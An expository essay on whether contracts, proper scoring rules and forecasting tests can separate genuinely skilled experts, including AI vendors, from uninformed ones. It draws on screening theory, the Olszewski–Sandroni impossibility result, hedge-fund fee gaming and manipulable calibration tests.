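# Using contracts to tell real from claimed expertise in AI systems

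## What it means for a contract to reveal expertise

A company that sells an AI system may claim that the system forecasts accurately, behaves safely or gives sound medical or legal advice. Buyers and regulators often can't check such claims directly, because they may lack the training to judge an answer, and the outcome that would show whether it was right may be months away. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to performance in real work. A buyer can instead offer a contract that ties pay to results and see which vendors accept. If only a competent vendor would find the terms attractive, acceptance is evidence of competence, and the buyer has it before any work begins, though it is difficult to know when this inference is sound.

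Economists call the party that offers a contract the principal and the party that accepts or declines it the agent. One problem that can arise between them, adverse selection, occurs when the agent knows its own quality and the principal does not, so an offer meant for good agents also attracts bad ones. Another, moral hazard, occurs when the agent can lower its effort or quality after signing without the principal seeing it. The economists Maskin and Riley trace adverse selection to unequal information and moral hazard to the parties' inability to monitor each other's actions.

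A newly released AI system has little public record, so clients cannot tell a good one from a bad one. Many AI services also charge by the token (the fragment of text in which a language model reads and writes), which gives the seller a reason to supply needlessly long answers, as Zhang and colleagues observe. Zhang and colleagues combine the two problems in one small model. An agent has a type, which represents its capability, and chooses an action, which represents how much effort or computing power it uses. The client sees neither, so payment can depend only on the value of the finished work, which also varies by chance. The agent accepts the contract if the payment it expects exceeds the cost of its effort, and then decides how hard to work.

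A screening contract is one that informed experts accept and uninformed experts decline. An informed expert is a person or system that knows, at least approximately, the true probabilities of the outcomes in question. An uninformed expert claims this knowledge but lacks it. In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011), the buyer wants the informed expert to sign and reveal what it knows, and the uninformed expert, who knows no more than the buyer, to decline. A principal can also offer a menu of contracts from which the agent picks one. No agent then needs to decline, because the choice of contract is itself informative.

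The idea is older than AI and comes largely from the study of insurance and pricing. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) analyses a market in which customers know how likely they are to have an accident and insurers do not. Claims reveal who is high-risk only after the policies are sold, so insurers do better to offer two policies, one with full cover at a high price and one with partial cover at a lower price per unit of cover. High-risk customers choose full cover. Low-risk customers accept partial cover because they seldom expect to need the rest. The gap in cover keeps high-risk customers out of the cheaper policy, but it also leaves low-risk customers without full cover. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) finds a similar pattern in a firm that sells several grades of a product and cannot tell keen buyers from indifferent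 ones before a sale. The firm lowers the quality of its cheap grade so that keen buyers will not settle for it. In both cases, the principal has to design each option so that customers meant for a different one will not choose it.

### Two vendors and one menu

Suppose a buyer has many similar jobs and faces two kinds of vendor. The strong kind succeeds on 90% of jobs and the weak kind on 60%. The buyer knows these rates but not which kind a given vendor is. The buyer offers each vendor a choice between a flat fee of 2 per job and a contract that pays 10 for a success and charges the vendor 30 for a failure. Before the vendors' costs, the expected pay per job is as follows.

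| Contract | Strong vendor (90%) | Weak vendor (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 for a success, minus 30 for a failure | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 |

The strong vendor takes the second contract and the weak one takes the fee, so the buyer learns which is which without testing either. If the buyer withdraws the fee, the second contract becomes a screening contract, which the strong vendor still signs and the weak one declines. If the buyer raises the fee above 6, the strong vendor takes it too, and the buyer learns nothing from the choice.

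The menu reveals only whether a vendor's success rate is above a threshold. A vendor with success rate *s* expects 40*s* − 30 from the second contract, which exceeds the flat fee of 2 whenever *s* is above 80%. A vendor that succeeds 85% of the time would therefore make the same choice as one that succeeds 99% of the time. To set a useful threshold, the buyer needs some idea of the success rates it is likely to meet.

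The same terms reduce moral hazard. Suppose the strong vendor could save money after signing by running a cheaper model that succeeds on 80% of jobs. The vendor's expected pay would fall from 6 to 2 per job, so the switch would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 4 per job. Under the flat fee, any saving would make the switch worthwhile.

This works only if the vendor would have to pay the full penalty. If the vendor is a small firm with few assets, or a court refuses to enforce the clause, the most it can lose on a failure may be 5 rather than 30. The weak vendor then expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 from the second contract, prefers it to the fee, and makes the same choice as the strong vendor. Such a cap on the vendor's losses is a form of limited liability. The two sides must also agree on what counts as a failure, which is easier for a rainfall forecast than for legal advice, since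 a client with good advice can still lose in court.

The example also assumes that each vendor knows its own success rate. A weak vendor that sincerely believes it succeeds 90% of the time will sign the second contract and lose 6 per job on average, so its choice reveals only what it believes about its success rate. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that screening can still work when insurance customers don't know their individual risks, provided that their estimates are right on average. For vendors, this would mean that those who estimate their success rate at 90% actually average 90%. That condition fails if weak vendors are systematically overconfident.

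Finally, the vendors in the example care only about expected money. A cautious firm with an excellent system might still choose the flat fee, because one job in ten would cost it 30. Rothschild and Stiglitz consider a related case in which customers all hold the same belief about their own risk but differ in how much they dislike risk. Their choices can still sort them if the less cautious customers are also the safer ones. A buyer of AI services cannot be sure that the less cautious vendors have the better systems. A well-funded vendor with a mediocre system may accept a gamble that a rival with a better system but less money declines, especially if the well-funded vendor values the customer more than the fee.

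### Paying for honest forecasts

Forecasts need a different kind of payment, because a probability is rarely simply right or wrong. One dry day does not prove that a system was mistaken to put the chance of rain at 70%. The usual solution is a proper scoring rule, which sets the payment so that reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected pay. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the true belief maximizes expected pay, and argue that proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

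Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play to advantage. Brier's quadratic rule charges a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70%:

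- A report of 70% brings a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, so the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.
- A report of 90% brings 0.01 or 0.81, and the expected penalty is 0.25.
- A report of 50% brings 0.25 in either case.

An honest report minimizes the expected penalty whatever the forecaster believes. If the forecaster's belief is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected penalty equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term depends on how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster can't control. The second is the squared distance between report and belief, which is zero only when the two are equal. Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, prove the same split for events with any finite number of outcomes. Other rules that look just as reasonable can lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute distance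 between *p* and the outcome *y*, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest report but only 0.30 for a report of 100%, and so would do best to exaggerate.

A forecaster can be honest without knowing much, however. Suppose half the days in a town have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance, so it rains on half of all days. One forecaster can tell the two kinds of day apart. Another knows only the overall average and says 50% every morning. Both report exactly what they believe, but the first expects a penalty of 0.09 a day and the second 0.25. If the buyer pays 1 minus the penalty, the first expects to earn 0.91 a day and the second 0.75, so both are glad to sign.

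Less generous terms can screen out an uninformed forecaster, but only if the buyer knows what sort of days to expect. If the buyer pays 0.2 minus the penalty, the knowledgeable forecaster expects to gain 0.11 a day, and the one who always says 50% is certain to lose 0.05. But on a day when the true chance of rain is 50%, an informed expert also expects a penalty of 0.25, and declines. To attract informed experts whatever the true probability, the buyer must offer more than 0.25 before the penalty, and at that price anyone can say 50% and make a sure profit. *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) finds that contracts can often separate informed from uninformed experts when the parties can put probabilities on what they face, but that when they cannot, under broad conditions an uninformed expert will accept any contract that an informed one accepts.

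Scores become informative as outcomes accumulate. Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard comparison, in which two forecasters predict the same events and the one with the lower average penalty ranks higher. In the long run, no forecaster can beat one who reports the true probabilities. Between two imperfect forecasters, the ranking can depend on which proper scoring rule the buyer uses, even with unlimited data, so the buyer should choose a rule that suits the decision. The buyer has to wait for this evidence because it comes from the forecasters' record, and a forecaster's agreement to the contract adds nothing to that evidence if everyone would have accepted.

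The guarantee of honesty depends on the expert gaining only from the quality of the forecast. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that designers of scoring rules usually assume this. An expert who also cares what the buyer does next, such as a vendor who sells both the advice and the service it recommends, may give a dishonest forecast. In the rain example, saying 90% instead of 70% raises the expected penalty by only 0.04. A vendor that earned more than that whenever the buyer acted on a high forecast would do better to exaggerate.

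### Company, system and model

When the expertise comes from AI, "the agent" can mean at least three things: the company that sells the service, the system the company deploys, or the underlying model as it answers a single question. The assumptions behind the two-vendor menu fit some of these much better than others.

The company is the best fit for the party to the contract because it can sign, pay a penalty and care about profit, and it may hold private test results that show how good its product is. However, the success rate is that of the deployed system, which consists of the model, its instructions, its software tools, the documents it can search and any filters on its output. The company can change each of these after signing. Its acceptance is therefore evidence of what it believes about the system on the day it signs, and only continuing penalties give it a reason to keep the system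 as good as it was.

*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) treats an organisation that adopts a language model as the principal and the model itself as the agent, whose hidden characteristics are the representations it learned in training. The paper uses "screening" more broadly than the sense above, to mean any effort by the principal to find out about the agent, including benchmark tests. It contrasts this with signalling, in which information comes from the agent's side, as when a developer publishes a model card, a document that describes a model and its limits. Benchmark tests and model cards don't require the model to choose anything, but a screening contract does, so it works only if the model's choices respond to the terms on offer.

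Zhang and colleagues expect AI agents to make such choices, accepting and rejecting jobs on their own behalf. Their model assumes that an agent maximises its profit but not that it knows its own type, which it has to learn through costly experiments on itself or through experience on the job. They conclude from earlier studies that language models can judge the correctness of their own answers reasonably well in controlled settings and much less well on unfamiliar tasks. When a language model answers a single question, the contract may be just a sentence in its instructions, with points instead of money. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model then chooses as a profit-seeking vendor would.

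What acceptance reveals also depends on how many jobs each contract covers. Suppose the weak vendor's system succeeds on 95% of the easier half of jobs and 25% of the harder half, or 60% overall. If the vendor must take every job or none, it declines the contract with the penalty. If it can decide job by job and can tell the two halves apart, it accepts the easy ones and expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 on each, more than the strong vendor averages across all jobs. A buyer who saw only the accepted jobs could mistake the weak vendor for the better one. The vendor's choices would still show that it can tell which jobs it does well, which is useful to a buyer who has someone else to do the rest.

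A theorem about such contracts holds for every agent that meets its assumptions, though such an agent may be very unlike a real vendor or model. A simulation shows what follows from the numbers and behaviour its builders chose. Experiments show how actual models respond to terms that researchers control, usually with little at stake. Live records show how well forecasts matched events that nobody could look up in advance, but they seldom show what the forecaster would have done under a different contract.

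## Why an uninformed expert accepts the same contracts as an informed one

Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who knows nothing can safely report 50%. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example of a contract under which no answer is safe, and prove that it still fails to screen out an uninformed expert, because the expert can choose its answer at random.

### One event and two kinds of expert

The basic model has a single event, which either happens or doesn't. An expert that signs the contract must report a probability *p* for the event before anyone sees the outcome. The contract fixes a transfer for each combination of report and outcome, and the money can go in either direction. An expert that declines keeps its current wealth.

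An informed expert receives a signal that gives the true probability to within a small margin. The expert accepts the contract if reporting honestly is at least as good in expectation as declining, even when the true probability is at the least favourable point within that margin. Olszewski and Sandroni require the expert to accept at every possible signal, because the buyer wants the answer whatever it is. The contract must therefore appeal to an expert that knows the chance is 3% as well as to one that knows it is 50%.

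An uninformed expert judges the contract by its worst case. It accepts only if some way of reporting leaves it no worse off in expectation under every probability from 0 to 1. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this literature, links this attitude to a decision rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which values an uncertain prospect by its lowest expected utility over a set of possible probabilities. An expert this cautious should be easy to deter. A less cautious expert with a guess about the probability would accept every contract the cautious one accepts, since the guess is one of the probabilities the cautious expert already considers.

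Olszewski and Sandroni make two more assumptions that favor the buyer: the buyer can pay large sums, and an informed expert reports honestly even if the contract gives it no reason to. They still find that the uninformed expert accepts any contract that the informed expert accepts.

The proof requires that the expert lose at least some minimum amount whenever it has to pay, even if only the time it takes to pay. This guarantees that an informed expert who accepts the contract expects to gain rather than just break even. For example, suppose an expert cares only about expected money, knows the probability to within one percentage point, and loses at least 1 whenever it has to pay. If it accepts the contract, it must expect to gain at least 0.01 at every probability.

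### A contract with no safe report

The example in Olszewski and Sandroni's paper includes a small adjustable bonus. When the bonus is 0.1, the value they suggest, the expert receives the following amounts, where a negative amount means the expert pays the buyer.

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 50% | (1 − *p*)² − 1.4 | *p*² + 1.1 |
| *p* of 50% or more | (1 − *p*)² + 1.1 | *p*² − 1.4 |

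A low report is in effect a bet against the event, and a high report is a bet on it. The expert loses between 0.4 and 1.15 if the bet is wrong, whatever the report.

An informed expert accepts the contract because it expects to gain. If it knows that the chance is 25% and says so, its expected payoff is 0.25 × (−0.8375) + 0.75 × 1.1625 = 0.6625. The expected payoff from an honest report is lowest when the chance is exactly 50%, but it is still positive, at 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.5 × (−1.15) = 0.1.

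An uninformed expert that reports a single number has no such guarantee. A report of 100% earns 1.1 if the event happens and loses 0.4 if it doesn't, so it loses on average whenever the true chance is below 27%. A report of 0% loses on average whenever the true chance is above 73%. Every number in between also loses on average under some probabilities, so an expert that fears the worst case would reject them all.

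But the expert can toss a coin and report 25% on heads and 75% on tails:

| Report | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.8375 | 1.1625 |
| 75% | 1.1625 | −0.8375 |
| Coin toss between them | (−0.8375 + 1.1625) ÷ 2 = 0.1625 | (1.1625 − 0.8375) ÷ 2 = 0.1625 |

The expert now expects 0.1625 whichever outcome occurs, so its expected payoff doesn't depend on the true probability. It may still lose money, but it knows the odds of that because its own coin sets them. It signs the contract, and the buyer receives a report that contains no information about the event.

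A less generous contract would not help, because it would deter some informed experts but not the uninformed one. The uninformed expert can toss a coin to choose between reporting 0% and 100%, which earns an expected 0.35 in either outcome, more than tossing between 25% and 75%. If the buyer cut every transfer by 0.2, the uninformed expert could still expect to earn 0.15, while an informed expert that honestly reported 50% would expect to lose 0.1.

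The contract also gives an informed expert a reason to exaggerate. An expert that knows the chance is 25% expects 0.725 if it reports 0%, but only 0.6625 if it reports 25%. The buyer could correct this with a proper scoring rule, but an uninformed expert would still accept the contract, since the theorem covers every contract that the informed expert accepts.

### The game against Nature

The coin toss works in this example because the payments are symmetric. Olszewski and Sandroni use an argument from game theory to show that some randomised report works against any contract.

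1. Imagine that the expert plays against an opponent, which game theorists call Nature. Nature picks the true probability of the event, the expert picks a report, and Nature tries to make the expert's expected pay as low as possible.
2. Suppose Nature has to move first and reveal its choice. The expert then knows the probability, just as an informed expert would. It reports that probability and expects a gain, because the informed expert accepts the contract at every probability.
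3. Now suppose the expert has to move first, but may commit to a set of odds over several reports instead of a single report. By the minimax theorem, in a version that the mathematician Ky Fan published in 1953, the expert can guarantee itself as much as before, or as close to it as it likes.
4. The expert therefore has one randomised report that brings an expected gain against every probability Nature might pick. These include 0 and 1, at which the outcome is certain. So the expert expects to gain if the event happens and also if it doesn't.

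The expert loses nothing by moving first, because Nature cannot benefit from being unpredictable. Suppose Nature tossed a coin to choose between a chance of 20% and a chance of 80%. The event would then have a 50% chance of happening, and the expert has a good reply to that. The same holds for any mixture of probabilities, because the mixture is itself a probability and the contract has to reward an expert for knowing it.

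In the example, the worst probability for the expert is 50%. An expert that knew this probability could expect at most 0.35, by reporting 0% or 100%. An expert that knows nothing can guarantee itself the same expected payoff by tossing a coin to choose between those two reports.

For a single event, the expert never needs to mix more than two reports. The proof shows that a suitable mixture exists but does not give a method for finding it.

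### More data

Olszewski and Sandroni extend the theorem to an endless series of events, so even a long run of outcomes does not let the buyer screen out the coin-tosser. The expert announces a complete theory at the start, which gives a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. The transfer in each period can depend on the theory and on everything that has happened so far. If an informed expert expects a gain whichever theory is true, an uninformed expert can draw a theory at random, with suitable probabilities, and expect a gain on every possible sequence.

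This version requires bounded transfers, so each theory has a limit that no single transfer exceeds. The expert also gives less weight to later payments than to earlier ones. Together, these assumptions ensure that two sequences that agree for a long time bring almost the same total pay, a form of continuity that the minimax theorem needs. Olszewski and Sandroni describe the bound as a form of limited liability. Their proof does not cover unlimited transfers, but few vendors could credibly promise to pay an unlimited sum. A test that a forecaster passes or fails on a long record is a special case of such a contract, with a high payoff for passing.

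### What the theorem depends on

The theorem assumes that every probability is possible. In the town where each day has either a 90% or a 10% chance of rain, the buyer could screen out uninformed forecasters by paying 0.2 minus Brier's penalty. Randomising doesn't help an uninformed forecaster, since the expected penalty is 0.41 for a coin toss between 10% and 90%, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 50%. The minimax argument fails here because no day has a 50% chance of rain, so the contract doesn't have to attract an expert who knows that the chance is 50%.

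The result also requires the informed expert to accept the contract at every probability. Suppose any chance of rain is possible and the buyer again offers 0.2 minus the penalty. An informed expert signs only if it knows that the chance is below about 28% or above about 72%. An uninformed expert that fears the worst case always declines, because any report, fixed or random, has an expected penalty of at least 0.25 in one of the two outcomes, which is more than the 0.2 offered. A signature would therefore be evidence of knowledge, although an overconfident forecaster who wrongly felt sure of rain would also sign. The buyer would get no advice on the most uncertain days.

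Other results avoid the theorem's conclusion by relaxing one of its conditions. Babaioff and colleagues start from this "powerful negative result". *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) shows that a contract with one fixed payment and one fixed penalty can separate genuine experts from uninformed ones if the genuine experts can acquire information.

The uninformed expert must also stick to the report it picks at random. Before the coin toss, the plan to report 25% or 75% is good in both outcomes. Once the coin has landed on 25%, that report loses on average if the true chance is above 58%. An expert that then reassessed the contract by its worst case would want to withdraw. The theorem therefore applies to an expert that evaluates the whole plan in advance and then carries it out. A software vendor could do this easily by programming the random choice into the system.

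The report also must not affect the outcome. If a factory owner repairs a machine after hearing that it has a 75% chance of failing, the report makes failure less likely. The coin toss between 25% and 75% protects the expert only if the event is equally likely after either report.

Finally, the theorem assumes that both experts have the same wealth and attitude to risk. As with the cautious vendors, a difference in either would help the buyer only if uninformed experts tended to be more cautious than informed ones.

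### Investment managers who imitate skill

The buyer in Olszewski and Sandroni's model receives a forecast, but investors in a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool, may see only the returns. Foster and Young (2010) prove in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that managers with no special ability can collect a sizable part of the fees meant for skilled ones. The unskilled manager corresponds to the uninformed expert, but gets randomness from the financial markets instead of from a coin toss.

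Their earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), explains the method with an example, simplified here by leaving out interest and fixed fees. A manager with no skill has $100 million to invest and a contract that pays 20% of any gain. The manager sells options, which are promises to pay the holder if some event occurs, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market by the end of the year. The event has a 10% chance, so a promise to pay $1 million sells for $100,000. The manager sells about 111 of these options, which raises $11.1 million and brings the fund to $111.1 million, just enough to pay every holder if the event occurs.

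There is a 90% chance that the event does not occur and the fund grows by 11.1%. If the event does occur, the option holders take everything. On average the fund is worth 0.9 × 111.1 = 100 million, so the manager has added nothing. The manager's fee is 2.2 million in a good year and zero in a bad one, or 2 million on average. The investors pay that fee, so they expect to end the year with 98 million.

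In the full example, the fund also earns 4% interest and the manager collects a yearly fee of 2% of the fund. Foster and Young calculate that the manager would expect to earn more than $19 million over five years. The fund has a 59% chance of surviving all five years, in which case nobody discovers the scheme.

The same method can imitate any record. To match a skilled manager who beats the market by 3% a year, an unskilled one places a bet each year that multiplies the fund by 1.03 with probability 1/1.03 and otherwise wipes it out. After ten years, the skilled manager is ahead of the market by a factor of 1.03¹⁰ = 1.34. The imitator has a 1/1.34, or 74%, chance of matching that record, and so expects at least 74% of the skilled manager's fees, as long as the contract never requires the manager to pay. But the imitator's fund is also worth, on average, only 74% as much as the skilled manager's.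 Investors therefore pay the imitator at least as much per dollar of expected final value as they pay the skilled manager.

Foster and Young's figures for the chance that an imitator survives show how this depends on the record:

| Yearly return above the market | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
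| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A spectacular twenty-year record is therefore hard to fake, but an imitator can aim for a modest one. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, consider an investor who initially gives a manager a 50% chance of being talented and then sees the manager beat the market by 8% every year. After one year, the investor should raise that probability only to 52%. Reaching 95% would take about 38 years of unbroken success.

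The imitator doesn't have to be dishonest, either. Foster and Young distinguish con artists, who know they lack skill, from unskilled managers who imagine they have it, and point out that the fee gives both a reason to take the same bets. They also cite a 2004 finding by Agarwal and Naik that many hedge funds' returns resembled those from selling options that pay out in a market crash. Foster and Young acknowledge that the resemblance doesn't prove the managers were consciously gaming their fees.

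### Postponed bonuses, clawbacks and deposits

Regulators and investors have proposed changes to managers' pay, such as postponing the bonus until several years of results are in. Noe and Young consider a trader who each year makes a bet that has a 5% chance of ruin and otherwise beats the market by 5%. If the trader receives 20% of the gain each year, five good years bring bonuses totaling about 5% of the fund. If the bank pays only at the end of the five years, the gains have compounded to 28% and the bonus is 5.6%. Allowing for the 23% chance of ruin over that period, the expected bonus is about 4.3% of the fund under either scheme, so the delay barely affects the temptation to make the bet.

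A clawback lets investors recover bonuses they have already paid if later results are bad. Like a postponed bonus, it can at most leave an imitator with nothing if the bets fail, and the imitator still keeps the money if they succeed. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* concludes that neither reform eliminates the opportunity for gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies.

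If investors instead required managers to put their own money into the fund, the fees from other people's money would be just as attractive to an unskilled manager, because the bets are fair and the manager's stake keeps its expected value. Foster and Young add that a manager could cancel out the risk to the stake with private trades elsewhere.

Penalties look more promising, since they make the imitator pay for a crash. A ruined manager may have no money left, so the investors must collect a deposit in advance and hold it somewhere safe. But the larger the deposit, the more profit a skilled manager gives up by not investing it. In the example with 100 million dollars, suppose a skilled manager can earn 11.1% with certainty. The table shows each manager's expected gain from signing, in millions of dollars.

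| Deposit | Skilled manager | Unskilled imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 − 1.11 = 1.11 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 20 | 2.22 − 2.22 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 30 | 2.22 − 3.33 = −1.11 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The skilled manager gives up the 11.1% that the deposit would have earned, and the imitator has a 10% chance of losing the deposit. Both will sign if the deposit is below 20 million and refuse if it is above. Foster and Young prove in the working paper that the two thresholds are the same for any record that a skilled manager can deliver with certainty, so a penalty that keeps out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones.

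This seems to conflict with the two-vendor menu, in which a penalty of 30 for each failure drove the weak vendor away. That vendor failed on 40% of jobs and could not change that rate, whereas a fund manager can choose to fail rarely but badly. An AI vendor could do the same if it were able to trade many small failures for an occasional disaster, for example by selling a maintenance system that skips expensive safety checks and nearly always avoids an accident. The strong vendor also had no other profitable use for the money it stood to lose.

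The result on deposits assumes that managers care only about expected money. Lagziel and Lehrer (2016), in *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, note that requiring managers to invest their own money can deter unskilled ones who dislike risk. They accept that a deposit fails when investors judge each manager separately, but avoid this problem by pooling the deposits of competing managers.

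Noe and Young, citing the 2010 article, state that only schemes that impose severe personal penalties for bad performance are effective. This is compatible with the result on deposits if the penalty ties up no capital. A manager who is certain to succeed loses nothing by accepting the threat of a lifetime ban, while an imitator might actually receive one. But few skilled managers are certain to succeed, and a severe enough ban would frighten many of them too. Noe and Young also point out that the worst a firm can do under an incentive contract is dismiss an employee and withhold the bonus.

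### Seeing how the returns arose

Foster and Young's impossibility result concerns contracts that depend only on returns. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (2015) likewise attributes the result to the assumption that nobody can observe the managers' strategies. In the example, the returns look excellent until the year of the crash, but the fund's list of positions would show at once that it had promised its entire value to option holders. An investor who saw the list could estimate the chance of ruin from the price of the options.

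For this reason, Foster and Young (2008) argue in *The Not-So-Real-McCoy*, an article on the hedge fund industry, that far greater transparency is the only solution. They say the industry has a strong interest in providing it, because investors who cannot tell good funds from bad may lose confidence in all of them. In a revised version of the working paper, Foster and Young (2008) warn that unskilled managers may drive out skilled ones unless the skilled managers find a way to distinguish themselves other than by their track records.

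Transparency also has limits. The scheme in the example is deliberately simple, and Foster and Young say it is extremely challenging to design a measure of risk that a manager cannot evade with more complicated trades. Seeing the risk clearly may not be enough either, because, as Noe and Young observe, taking risks is a manager's job, and a talented manager may hold positions that could also ruin the fund. The investor would still have to judge whether the chance of ruin was lower than the market believed, which is the kind of judgement they hired an expert to make.

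## Forecasting tests that can be passed without knowledge

Many forecasts are made without a contract. A national weather service has no single client whose payments could depend on its accuracy, and few scientists are paid according to how each prediction turns out. The usual alternative is a statistical test, in which a tester compares a forecaster's record with what happened and passes or fails the forecaster. An uninformed expert who wants the reputation that comes with passing then has a reason to choose forecasts that will pass the test instead of trying to make accurate ones.

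### The calibration test

The best-known test checks calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster used. The test can expose forecasters who are badly wrong. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's figures on political and financial pundits. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

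The statistician Dawid proved in 1982 that a forecaster who knows the process behind the data, and reports its probabilities, is certain to be calibrated in the long run. For weather forecasts, the process is the rule that sets each day's chance of rain given everything that has happened before. Dawid's result holds for every process, so the tester doesn't need a theory of the weather to check calibration.

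The reverse doesn't hold. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) shows this with a place where it rains every other day. The first two forecasters below are the paper's main example, and it mentions the third in passing.

| Forecaster | Rainy days | Dry days | Calibration error | Spread within groups | Brier's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
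| C | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

B passes the calibration test without having noticed the pattern, while C, who has noticed it, fails because it rains on all of C's 75% days. The table splits Brier's penalty into calibration error and spread. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a forecast and the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast. Spread, which statisticians call the refinement score, measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. Foster and Hart argue that expertise lies in grouping days that really are alike, so testers should look at the whole penalty.

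Removing the part of the penalty that comes from poor calibration, by contrast, takes only a record of past forecasts and outcomes. If it has rained on 40% of the days for which a forecaster said 70%, anyone can read the next 70% as 40%. Foster and Hart prove that this correction, updated daily, lowers Brier's penalty in the long run by at least the original calibration error, whatever the weather. The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, but a more elaborate method that chooses forecasts partly at random achieves both the lower penalty and calibration. In a later paper, *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) find that a forecaster who is calibrated under Brier's rule is also calibrated under every other bounded proper scoring rule. The value of sorting days by their chance of rain still depends on the choice of rule.

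A tester can make calibration harder to achieve by checking parts of the record separately. Suppose two rainy days always alternate with two dry days, and B gives a 50% chance of rain every day. B is calibrated over the whole record, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However, Foster and Vohra's survey reports a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster with no knowledge can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out.

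### How an uninformed forecaster becomes calibrated

B was lucky that it rained on half of all days. Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that an uninformed forecaster can be calibrated without luck, whatever the weather, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a small version in which the forecaster says only 25% or 75%. It passes this coarse test if, in the long run, rain falls on at most half of the days when it said 25% and at least half of the days when it said 75%.

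The forecaster keeps two tallies. The shortfall is half the number of 75% days minus the number of those days on which it rained. The surplus is the number of rainy 25% days minus half the number of 25% days. Each morning it follows three rules:

1. If the shortfall is zero or less, say 75%.
2. Otherwise, if the surplus is zero or less, say 25%.
3. If both are positive, choose at random, with the odds of 25% against 75% equal to the shortfall against the surplus.

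Suppose that after 20 days the forecaster has said 75% ten times, with rain on four of those days, and 25% ten times, with rain on eight. The shortfall is 1 and the surplus is 3, so it next says 25% with probability 1/4 and 75% with probability 3/4. If it rains, the shortfall has a 3/4 chance of falling by 0.5, and the surplus has a 1/4 chance of growing by 0.5. If it stays dry, the chances are the same, but the shortfall grows or the surplus falls. A tally below zero does no harm, so it counts as zero. The sum of the squares of the two tallies then grows by 0.25 on average whether or not it rains, and it never grows faster than that under the other two rules. After 10,000 days the expected sum is therefore at most 2,500, so neither tally should average more than 50 days, or 0.5% of the record.

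The guarantee depends on the random choice. If it rained whenever the forecast was below 50% and stayed dry otherwise, a forecaster with a fixed rule would be on the wrong side of 50% every day. When the forecast is chosen at random, even weather designed to defeat the forecaster cannot depend on the result of a draw that has not yet happened. Finer forecasts take longer to calibrate. Under the proof in Foster and Vohra's survey, a forecaster who rounds to the nearest tenth needs a record much longer than 1,000 days.

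### Any test with a deadline

Other tests share calibration's weakness. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed this for all tests that end after a finite number of periods and rarely reject a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. An uninformed expert who knows the test can pass it, on every possible sequence of outcomes, with almost the same probability that the test guarantees to a true expert. A test that can be passed this way is called manipulable. The proof uses the same minimax argument that showed the contracts fail.

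An uninformed expert can pass because the test must never, or only rarely, reject a true expert. Suppose the tester must decide after a single day and may wrongly reject a true expert at most 5% of the time. If the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the tester has to accept the forecast, because a true expert who says 30% sees rain on 30% of such days. The tester can reject only a forecast of 5% or less when it rains, or 95% or more when it doesn't, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can always pass by saying 30%.

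A longer record gives the tester more data, but also many more processes that might have produced it. In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) describes a tester who compares the forecaster's theory with a benchmark, such as a fair coin toss each day, and passes the forecaster if the theory gave the observed sequence a higher probability. Ten days of rain or no rain can unfold in 1,024 ways, each with probability 1/1,024 under the benchmark. The uninformed forecaster picks one of these sequences at random, assigns it probability zero, and assigns 1/1,023 to each of the others. It fails only if the weather follows the sequence it picked, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening whatever the weather does.

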